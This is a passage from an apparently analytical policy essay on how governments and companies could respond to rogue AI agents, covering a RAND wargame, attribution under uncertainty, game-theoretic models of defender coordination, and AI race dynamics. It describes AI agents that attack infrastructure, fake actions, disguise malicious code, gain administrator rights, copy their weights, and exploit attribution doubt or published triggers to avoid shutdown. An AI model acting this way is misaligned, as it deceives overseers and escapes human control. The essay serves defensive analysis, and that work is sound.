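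The law also depends on intent. Under the main American hacking statute, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. No human had directed the agents in the Hugging Face attack. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a former Justice Department cybersecurity official said he would not use that statute for such cases, while another lawyer thought that companies could hardly claim ignorance after the second or third incident.

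### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how officials might handle this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from the spring of 2025. Fifty people, 11 to 14 per run, played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the last run came from government, while the third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

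In the first half, a massive cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It had killed twenty-six people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the country, and similar attacks were being reported around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents had not communicated with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

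In all four runs, the players debated who the attacker was because their choice of response depended on it. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that would call for a forceful response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to cooperate with China at once to lock down networks before the AI agents spread further. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The conflict was sharpest over China, since the United States could hardly mobilize against it in the Taiwan Strait while seeking its close help against the agents.

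The players leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive, when they did not know whether more attacks were coming. This was dangerous because they had not agreed on a target. They asked for ways to trace an AI agent's owner quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to strike back at them but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

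Attribution unsurprisingly came up in every run, because RAND wrote the scenario so that the culprit was unknown at first. The team also made small changes between runs, and the report does not include the number of players who favored each response. The exercise was too easy in one respect, because after a week the players received a confirmed answer about the culprit that they had no reason to doubt. Real officials would probably get an estimate from agencies that might disagree.

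### Acting on a probability

An invented example shows how an estimate affects the decision. Let p be the probability that a rogue AI is responsible, and suppose that a rival state is responsible otherwise. The government can cooperate with the rival, confront it, or only harden its own defenses. The expected losses, in arbitrary units, are:

- cooperate: 80 − 70p
- confront: 20 + 80p
- only harden: 40

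If the government cooperates with its rival, it loses 80 when the rival is the attacker, because it has opened its defenses to an enemy, and 10 when the attacker is an AI. If it confronts the rival, it loses 20 when the rival is guilty and 100 when the rival is innocent, because the two states fight each other while the AI spreads. If it hardens its defenses, it loses 40 either way.

| p | Cooperate | Confront | Only harden | Lowest loss |
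|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 73 | 28 | 40 | Confront |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 40 | 40 | Confront or harden |
| 0.40 | 52 | 52 | 40 | Harden |
| 0.57 | 40.1 | 65.6 | 40 | Harden, by a hair |
| 0.80 | 24 | 84 | 40 | Cooperate |

Confronting the rival is better than hardening when 20 + 80p < 40, or p < 0.25. Cooperating is better than hardening when 80 − 70p < 40, or p > 4/7 (about 0.57). Between those values, a rational government only hardens, protecting its own systems but doing nothing to remove the AI. It may have enormous latent power yet mobilize very little of it, even if nobody in the government is lazy or cowardly.

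At p = 0.4, an immediate and certain answer would cut the expected loss from 40 to 16, but a doubtful answer may not reduce it at all. Suppose investigators are equally likely to be right whoever is guilty. At p = 0.4, their finding changes what the government does only if they are right more than two-thirds of the time. If they are right 60 percent of the time and they blame an AI, p rises only to 0.5, and the government continues hardening. So an AI could gain time by keeping investigators unsure, without framing anyone convincingly.

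Allies can also choose different responses even when each acts correctly on its own estimate of p. A government that puts p at 0.2 would confront, one that puts it at 0.4 would harden, and one that puts it at 0.6 would cooperate.

The width of the range depends on the invented numbers. If the AI keeps spreading, the expected loss from hardening rises, and once it reaches 52 the range disappears and the government has to gamble on one of the other two options. A real government could also combine measures. Hardening its defenses while talking to the rival through a back channel might work better than any of the three options alone. RAND's players wanted to set up such a channel before any crisis.

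### Slow answers and wrong ones

NotPetya, a destructive computer program, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world on June 27, 2017. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom would not have brought the files back. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. The United States, Britain and several of their allies did not publicly blame Russia until mid-February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. An AI that doubled its resources every month, as in the earlier example, would have had about 200 times as many by then.

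The comparison is somewhat unfair, because governments had less reason to hurry once the program had done its damage. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the CIA had reached the same conclusion by November 2017, so about three months of the delay came after the CIA was confident. But a joint response needs the allies to agree, and one agency's private confidence is not enough to secure that agreement.

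A quick answer may also be wrong, especially when several AI systems contributed to a failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 30 people play a naval battle game and analyzed the results of 26. In each game, which lasted up to seven minutes, the player deployed five aircraft with advice from one AI system on defense and another on attack. Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defense, and players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually. After a bad game, however, many players kept their defensive approach and delayed their attack, which mattered much less. The sample was small, and the researchers inferred what players blamed from changes in how they played. Professional investigators would have more time and training, but they would also have to consider far more than two AI systems.

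Investigators of AI incidents may also need AI to read the records, and that AI can misjudge them. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the Hugging Face transcripts at roughly 10,000 novels' worth of text. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. These analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and Hjalmar Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis agent failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated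 the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

The investigators saw no sign that their analysis agents were lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Agents had also faked actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the messages significantly, but could not rule it out.

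Wijk and colleagues say that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had, and people did catch the misleading account of the malicious code. Albergotti's conclusion that countering AI with AI had been put to a real test and had come up short is therefore only half right. But the investigators had six days on site, and some of their understanding changed on the last day. A cabinet that needed an answer by the evening might have received the charitable version, which made deliberate deception look like a misunderstanding.

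### Acting without an answer, and getting one faster

Some actions are right whoever is responsible for an attack. Smith and colleagues call these no-regret responses. Their players named strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating a data center does more than the hardening in the invented example, because it can take computing power away from the AI. If such measures slow a rogue AI down enough, defenders can manage for a while without knowing who is responsible. But the measures work best at home, because no government can isolate a data center in a rival's territory without the rival's help.

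Attribution can be very fast when a company hosts the model and logs its activity, as with Anthropic's one-day search of its records and OpenAI's 15-minute alert in September. But logs only help if someone examines them with the right question in mind. In July, OpenAI had much of the evidence on its own systems and still missed the connection at first.

They also belong to the company that may have the most to lose from the answer. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that the players had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model themselves and depended on what its developer chose to share. The government in the scenario had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting the government's own failure.

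Legislators have tried to reduce this dependence by making developers report incidents. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the RAND scenario, the agents were taking over factories after a week, so California's 15-day deadline would be too slow for an attack that fast, but the shorter deadlines could make a real difference.

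The definitions are a bigger weakness than the deadlines. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so in most cases their laws also apply only after actual harm. The state office that receives California's reports told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's rules, and OpenAI has since asked for stricter ones.

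A wider definition would not have helped in the days after Hugging Face's disclosure, because a company can report only what it has noticed. It would be more useful to require every large developer to search its logs as soon as a victim publishes the traces of an AI attack. OpenAI would then have been looking for a match on July 16, and the search would have narrowed if the other developers had found none.

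None of this works well for models that anyone can download. People run them on their own computers, so there may be no customer account and no log outside the attacker's control. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model with none. A company came forward five days later, but there might have been none to do so if the model had been open. Halfway through, the European exercises introduced an open model that was as capable as the first and had few safeguards, which removed the governments' leverage over the original developer. Attackers can also retrain an open model, so tests of the published version no longer show how theirs behaves.

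Open weights have one advantage for investigators, who can download the model and try to reproduce what it did without asking anyone's permission, provided they can identify it and the attacker has not changed it much. With a closed model, they need the developer's cooperation. A closed model is easier to trace than an open one, but only while it stays on its developer's computers. If it copies its weights to machines elsewhere, the developer's logs end with the transfer, and the copy is then about as hard to follow as an open model.

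## Why each defender may wait for the others

Suppose every government and company with the power to act knows that an AI is trying to take control, knows which AI it is, and would lose badly if it succeeded. They might still do very little, because of free riding or an assurance problem. These problems call for different remedies, because a firm promise from everyone else to act would bring in a defender that was afraid of acting alone but give a free rider more reason to hold back.

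Suppose copies of the AI are running in nine countries. If any eight can stop it, the ninth can leave its data centers running and avoid the disruption. If all nine must act to stop it, no country wants to be the only one that shuts down its servers.

### Free riding

Economists have used the contest formula introduced earlier to study free riding in groups that compete for a prize. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, considered groups that lobby for something all their members would enjoy, whether or not they helped win it. Cleaner air and safety from an AI takeover are both examples.

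Let nine defenders each value safety at v, which means that each would give up v units of effort in exchange for certain safety. Let the AI value winning at 9v, so that its stake equals theirs combined. Each unit of effort costs one unit, however much a player has already spent, and m = 1. A defender that contributes h to the total H can expect to gain

v × H/(A + H) − h.

It adds effort until one more unit buys exactly one unit's worth of safety, which happens when

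vA/(A + H)² = 1.

The AI does the same calculation, but it keeps the whole prize, so it stops when

9vH/(A + H)² = 1.

Both conditions can hold only if A = 9H, so the defenders win one time in ten. Substituting this into either condition gives H = 0.09v and A = 0.81v. The nine defenders therefore commit a total of 0.09v, while their combined stake is 9v.

If a single body decided for all nine defenders, it would count the whole 9v when weighing each unit of effort. The two sides would then be symmetrical, so each side would commit 2.25v and the defenders would win half the time. The defenders would commit 25 times as much as before, but each one's expected gain, after subtracting its share of the effort, would rise from 0.09v to 0.25v. When they act separately, each defender judges the danger correctly but ignores the eight-ninths of the benefit that goes to the others.

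More defenders would not help if they still acted separately. If another 91 joined and the AI's stake stayed at 9v, the defenders would still commit 0.09v in total, split among the hundred of them, and would still win 10 percent of the time. If the hundred acted as one, they would win 92 percent of the time. Katz and colleagues noted how little the public spends to win a public good in their model, and thought voting was more likely to explain why governments provide one.

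The burden becomes very uneven when some defenders care more than others. *Optimal Group Contest*, by Lee and Song, reports Kyung Hwan Baik's result that only the members with the highest stake contribute anything in this kind of contest. If one of the nine defenders valued safety at 2v, perhaps because the AI was already inside its power grid, it would provide the entire defense and the other eight would contribute nothing. The defenders' chance of winning would rise only to 18 percent.

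### Where the free-riding result fails

The 10 percent figure assumes that the hundredth unit of effort is as burdensome as the first. In practice the first measures, such as blocking some accounts or isolating a few servers, are usually easy, and later ones are painful. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found that if the burden rises at least as steeply as the square of effort, larger groups are more effective than smaller ones, even though their members free ride. A lone opponent has to go on to the painful measures, which many defenders can avoid if each takes the easy first steps.

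The table gives the defenders' chance of winning under each assumption. With rising costs, x units of effort cost x²/2.

| Assumptions | Defenders act separately | Defenders act as one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine defenders, constant cost per unit | 10% | 50% |
| 100 defenders, constant cost per unit | 10% | 92% |
| Nine defenders, rising costs | 50% | 75% |
| Nine defenders, rising costs, AI works through nine copies | 25% | 50% |

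Rising costs raise the separate defenders' chance from 10 to 50 percent. But an AI can copy itself. If nine copies share its work while pursuing one aim, the AI gets the same cost advantage as the defenders without the free riding, and the defenders' chance falls to 25 percent.

The basic model also puts no limit on the AI's effort, but an AI in the early stages of a power grab would have limited resources. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the AI has 1 unit to spend and the nine defenders have 20 between them, again with constant costs. If each defender values safety at 10 units, they win 68 percent of the time when they act separately and 89 percent when they act as one. At 100 units, they win 90 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. Above 441 units, or about 200 times what each defender owns, free riding disappears because each defender spends everything it has.

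Such a valuation could make sense for people who expect to die if the AI wins, since they have no better use for their money. A government that expects to survive under the AI with less influence might value safety far less. Free riding therefore does the most harm when the AI has already gathered resources or when defenders think they could tolerate its victory.

Free riding also matters less if one defender can win alone. If only the company running the system can cut it off, and doing so costs it less than v, it has nobody to wait for. Having several such defenders can be worse than having one. Suppose any of the nine could stop the AI at a cost of 0.1v, they cannot consult one another, and all are equally likely to act. In equilibrium, each does nothing about three-quarters of the time, and there is a 7.5 percent chance nobody acts. With two defenders, that chance would be 1 percent.

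People also free ride less than the theory predicts. *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) reports an experiment in which each group had one strong player, who valued the prize more, and two weak ones. When the group's efforts added up, as in the model above, all players contributed significantly more than predicted. When only the best effort counted, the weak players left most of the work to the strong one. When only the worst effort counted, there was almost no free riding. A shutdown that fails if a single country leaves its servers on resembles that last case, so free riding may not be its main problem, though it does require every country to trust all the others.

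### Waiting for assurance

Economists study that trust with global games, models in which each player has a slightly different estimate of the situation and must guess what the others will do. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) applies them to bank runs and currency attacks. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) uses a version that also covers uprisings against a dictator. That version fits an AI that already has some hold on power.

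Many defenders each decide whether to act, and the response succeeds if the share that acts is at least θ. A defender that acts loses c regardless of the outcome and gains 1 if the response succeeds, for a net gain of 1 − c. One that stays out gets zero either way. A defender should therefore act only if it thinks the chance of success is at least c.

Let c be 0.4 and θ be 70 percent. If all the defenders act, each gains 0.6. If everyone knows θ exactly, and knows that the others know it, two outcomes are stable. Either all the defenders act because each expects the others to, or none act because each expects the others to stay out.

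Now suppose that each defender has a private estimate of θ that is very accurate but not perfect. A defender that estimates θ at just over 100 percent stays out because it thinks a response would probably fail even if everyone joined. One with an estimate of 99 percent also stays out, because it realizes that many others may have estimates above 100 percent and will stay out. The same reasoning applies at 98 percent, at 97, and so on down. At the other end, a defender that thinks almost no help is needed will act whatever the others do, which encourages those with slightly higher estimates to act too. The two chains of reasoning meet at 1 − c, which is 60 percent here.

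Morris and Shin offer a shortcut that gives the same answer. Because a defender doesn't know whether its estimate is higher or lower than other people's, it can treat every share of participants, from none to all, as equally likely. On that assumption, the chance that at least 70 percent will act is 30 percent. A defender needs a 40 percent chance to make joining worthwhile, so it stays out, and so does nearly everyone else. The response fails even though their estimates are accurate to within a percentage point or so and they all know it would have succeeded if everyone had joined.

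The model leaves out free riding, because a defender that stays home gains nothing from the others' success. In a real power grab, bystanders would also be safe if the others succeeded, giving them an extra reason to stay out. A real response would often face free riding as well as the problem the model describes, so the 60 percent cut-off may be optimistic.

The theory looks too pessimistic in another respect. Szkup and Trevino tested games of this kind in a laboratory (*Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*), and players with very precise information came close to the best outcome for everyone. This suggests people who can see clearly what a response requires may trust one another more than the model predicts. However, the players did not face an opponent with an interest in undermining that trust.

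### What common knowledge changes

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose intelligence agencies privately brief fifty governments that shutting down 70 percent of the affected data centers would stop the AI. Each government knows the figure but cannot be sure what the other 49 heard or how they interpreted it. If an inspector announces the same figure on live television while all fifty governments watch, each also knows that the others know it.

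In the model, the broadcast makes it possible again for everyone to act, but everyone may still wait. Morris and Shin use this effect to explain why financial markets can react strongly when a central banker merely repeats something obvious. Traders learn little about the economy from the statement but a lot about what other traders are now thinking. By the same logic, a reassuring public statement could do more harm than a private one. If a respected official says on television that the situation is under control, even governments that don't believe it may expect the others to stay out.

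### Two experiments on shared danger

The best-known experiments on this problem are about climate change. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with 30 groups of six students, each of whom was given €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the players lost everything they had left with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

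A player who paid a fair share of €20 and whose group succeeded kept the other €20. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed kept an average of €4 at 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Paying was therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90 percent risk, and even then only five of the ten groups reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. The five groups that failed at 90 percent risk missed the target narrowly, even though the players knew exactly how much they needed and could watch the account fill up. However, the players could not discuss their plans, and defenders against an AI presumably could.

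*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Players made nonbinding proposals and pledges, then bought chips for their group. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a danger point required, each member lost money.

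| What players knew | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Danger point 150 chips, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Danger point 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Danger point between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when the size of the loss was uncertain, but they did far worse when the danger point was uncertain. When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips and expected each member to buy 15, a player who skipped the five expensive ones saved €5 but brought on a loss of €15. When the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range cut the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. A chip that a player paid €1 for was then worth about €0.20 to that player and about €2 to the group as a whole. Uncertainty about the danger point therefore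 turned an assurance problem that groups could solve by talking into a free-riding problem that talking did not solve.

Players also became less honest in their pledges. With a known danger point, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the danger point was uncertain, players proposed higher group targets, but 82 percent gave less than they had pledged.

This suggests that defenders against an AI power grab need a good idea of how much action is enough and how long they have, even if they disagree on how bad a takeover would be. The amount of action and the time available may be harder to establish. Nobody knows what share of an escaped system's computers defenders would have to shut down to keep it from recovering, and that share could change daily as the system spread. The experiments had a fixed danger point, an indifferent opponent and stakes of a few euros. Real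 defenders would care far more about losing, but they would probably also be much less certain where the danger point was.

Partial knowledge of the danger point helps little. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed below some threshold of uncertainty and fail above it. Their results supported this. No group avoided the loss when the danger point was known only to lie between 140 and 160 chips, but 40 percent did when the range was 145 to 155.

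Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning helps groups that start out unsure how much they must contribute to avoid a disaster. The 240 players, in groups of six, had ten rounds to reach a target. Some groups knew it was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups got a surprise announcement that narrowed the range. Groups that knew the target had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42 percent for those that stayed uncertain. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 made no real difference, at 38 percent. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 percent, though with only ten groups per condition, that improvement could have been luck. Only two of the ten groups given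 this narrowest range contributed enough to guarantee safety, which required just $22 per player.

The 42 percent is still much higher than the nearly zero in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game. Players who could watch each other contribute over ten rounds did not give up as completely, even though the range of uncertainty was wider. Defenders who can see one another act, and have time to respond, may also do better than the one-round results suggest.

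### Triggers, alarms and leaders

If not knowing the danger point undermines cooperation, defenders can agree on a known one in advance. For instance, states could sign an agreement requiring them all to suspend a model within a day of an inspector confirming that its weights have left the developer's computers. Each signatory would know when to act, what to do and what to expect of the others. The agreement could also take effect only once states with, say, 80 percent of the world's AI computing power had signed it, so that signing carried little risk of having to act alone.

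Everyone knows, though, that an agreed trigger is not the real danger point. In 2009, governments adopted two degrees of warming as the limit beyond which climate change becomes dangerous, then pledged emission cuts that Barrett and Dannenberg considered virtually certain to miss it. A government that ignores an AI trigger may likewise reason that nothing terrible will happen that day. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend agreements that make staying out costly in itself. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join, so each country wanted to join as long as it expected the others to.

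An AI agreement might deny advanced chips to states that refuse to join. This penalty works slowly, so it would have to bring states into the agreement well before an emergency. Once a power grab has begun, a state that breaks its promise may gain or lose far more than any trade sanction could offset. An AI could also learn from a published trigger what to avoid, and a capable one might seek control by means the agreement does not mention. The trigger behind OpenAI's pause in August bound only OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of whether rival states would honor a shared one.

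A public alarm makes the threat common knowledge, which secret briefings cannot do. The experiments suggest that the alarm should also be specific. An instruction such as "Shut down these 40 data centers by Friday" gives defenders something to coordinate on, while a general warning about escaped AI may have as little effect as the wide range in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment. But the first reports of an attack are rarely precise, and officials lose time if they wait for more precise ones.

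After an alarm, defenders can promise each other that they will act. But Morris and Shin showed in a two-player version of their game that if each player benefits whenever the other acts, each will promise to act whatever it intends, so the other has little reason to believe it. The same problem arises in a power grab, because every defender is safer when the others act. Talking still often helps in practice. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups did better when players could share how they felt about the game and its prospects. Cooperative players persevered longer when the group fell behind, though determined free riders did not change their behavior.

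Lowering the cost of acting can also solve an assurance problem. If governments promised to compensate companies for an emergency shutdown and protect them from lawsuits, c might fall from 0.4 to 0.25. The cut-off would rise from 60 to 75 percent, and the response that needed 70 percent would succeed. Most of the benefit would come from each company knowing that the others also had less to lose. A common fund could reduce free riding by reimbursing defenders for part of what they spend. In the nine-defender example, refunding eight-ninths of each defender's costs would lead them all to act as a single body would, raising their chance of winning from 10 to 50 percent. But someone has to pay into the fund, and each defender would prefer that the others do it.

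The last remedy is a leader who moves first and in public. Suppose one government controls 30 percent of the data centers and visibly shuts them down. To reach 70 percent, the response needs 57 percent of the remaining data centers, which is below the 60 percent cut-off, so the others follow. If the leader controlled only 20 percent, the response would need 62.5 percent of the remainder, and the others would stay out. In this example, a leader must control just over a quarter of all data centers for the others to follow.

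Leadership does not reduce free riding. In the contest with constant costs, if one defender commits 0.05v at the start, the other eight cut their combined contribution to 0.04v, so the total stays at 0.09v. Anyone hoping to lead would therefore need to know whether the others are staying out because they fear acting alone or because they expect someone else to contribute.

A failed attempt can also make the next one harder. In Angeletos and colleagues' model, players who see the regime survive an attack conclude that it is stronger than they had hoped. A larger failed attack discourages them more, and another becomes possible only after enough new information arrives. A government that shuts down its data centers before it can get other governments to join could make them less willing to act.

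## Competitive pressure on AI companies to keep going

A frontier developer that catches its own model misbehaving can usually stop it faster than any government could. But if it halts the model to investigate, competitors may take its customers and its technical lead, and their models may be no safer. A company that is two years ahead of its rivals would keep most of its lead through a two-month halt, but one that is six weeks ahead could lose first place.

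Some of the reasons for continuing have little to do with money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company near the front can pull the industry towards safer practices, partly because rivals copy whatever helps it recruit. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), adds that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Both arguments become stronger as rivals' models become more dangerous, so people who sincerely fear AI can conclude that their own company should keep up. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he made clear that he was not recommending this acceleration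 as the right choice for researchers collectively.

### Would a company stop if its rivals did?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both free riding, which is a prisoner's dilemma when there are two players, and an assurance problem, or stag hunt. A company that knew its rivals had stopped would keep going in the first case and stop too in the second.

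In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would continue. Each cell gives company A's payoff first and company B's second, in invented units.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by stopping. A therefore continues in either case, and so does B, although each would get 3 instead of 1 if both stopped.

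The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who may each leave to chase a hare. In a stag hunt between AI companies, racing ahead alone is worth less to each company than a joint halt.

| Stag hunt | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will stop with probability p, then in the stag hunt A expects 4p from stopping and 3p + (1 − p) from continuing, so it stops if p is above one half. An inspector who can confirm that B's training has stopped raises p to nearly 1, so A stops without anyone having to make threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3p from stopping and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from continuing. Continuing is better by one point whatever p is, so if the inspector confirms that B has stopped, A learns only that it can now race ahead unopposed.

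The prisoner's dilemma therefore needs a penalty as well. A fine of 2 points for continuing would make stopping the better choice whatever the other company does, provided inspectors catch violators more than half the time. If the companies face the same choice repeatedly, the threat to resume for good once the other cheats can sometimes replace the fine. Cheating then gains 1 point today and loses 2 in every later round, so an agreement can hold if each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. AI that builds better AI would weaken this threat, because one secret training run might give a company a lead that nobody could close, and there would be no later round in which to punish it.

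Which game a company is playing depends partly on how dangerous it thinks its own model is. Suppose the 4 in the first table is the reward for racing ahead alone if nothing goes wrong. If a disaster would be no worse than coming last, the average reward for racing alone falls below the 3 for a joint halt once the chance of disaster passes 25 percent. If a disaster would be far worse, say −20, this happens at about 4 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Somebody with that estimate should prefer a joint halt to racing ahead alone. A rival that saw a 1 percent risk might still prefer to race, and inspections would then confirm that only the worried company was willing to stop.

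An open AI power grab would make disaster look nearly certain, so companies would lose most of their competitive reason to leave the model running. Competition does more harm earlier, when the evidence could still be the result of a glitch and stopping the model would still be fairly easy.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

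A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

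s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety.

Now suppose that everyone's capability is public and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake it. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins, and its chance of causing a disaster is 70 percent.

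The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 2 to give the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. A team that knows the race is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide it, while a team that knows nothing has to consider all the possible gaps, and in most of them the same cut would only add risk. Private information can be more dangerous than public information, though. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability, 67 percent when everything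 is public, and 50 percent when nobody knows anything.

AI developers' capabilities in 2026 are close to public knowledge, since outsiders can test every released model. The gaps between developers are also small. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei described leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart.

This result seems to conflict with the case for inspections, which would give companies more information about each other. But an inspector could report only whether a company had kept to a limit, without revealing how good its models were. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *AI race*, also points out that teams who learned that ignorance was safer might become secretive and find it harder to trust each other.

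The percentages are a poor guide to real companies because the model assumes a single finish line, no agreements between teams, and no benefit from a reputation for safety. Real companies sell one AI model after another, and Amodei says care has helped Anthropic to recruit. The simplest result, that a team with a narrow lead risks losing it by being cautious, is the most likely to apply to real companies.

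### Calls for a common pace

On July 28, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

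A saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees supplied 533 of the signatures, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduced an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. The estimate took workforce sizes from LinkedIn, and many of the employees counted do not build models. Support was stronger among company leaders, with signatories including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

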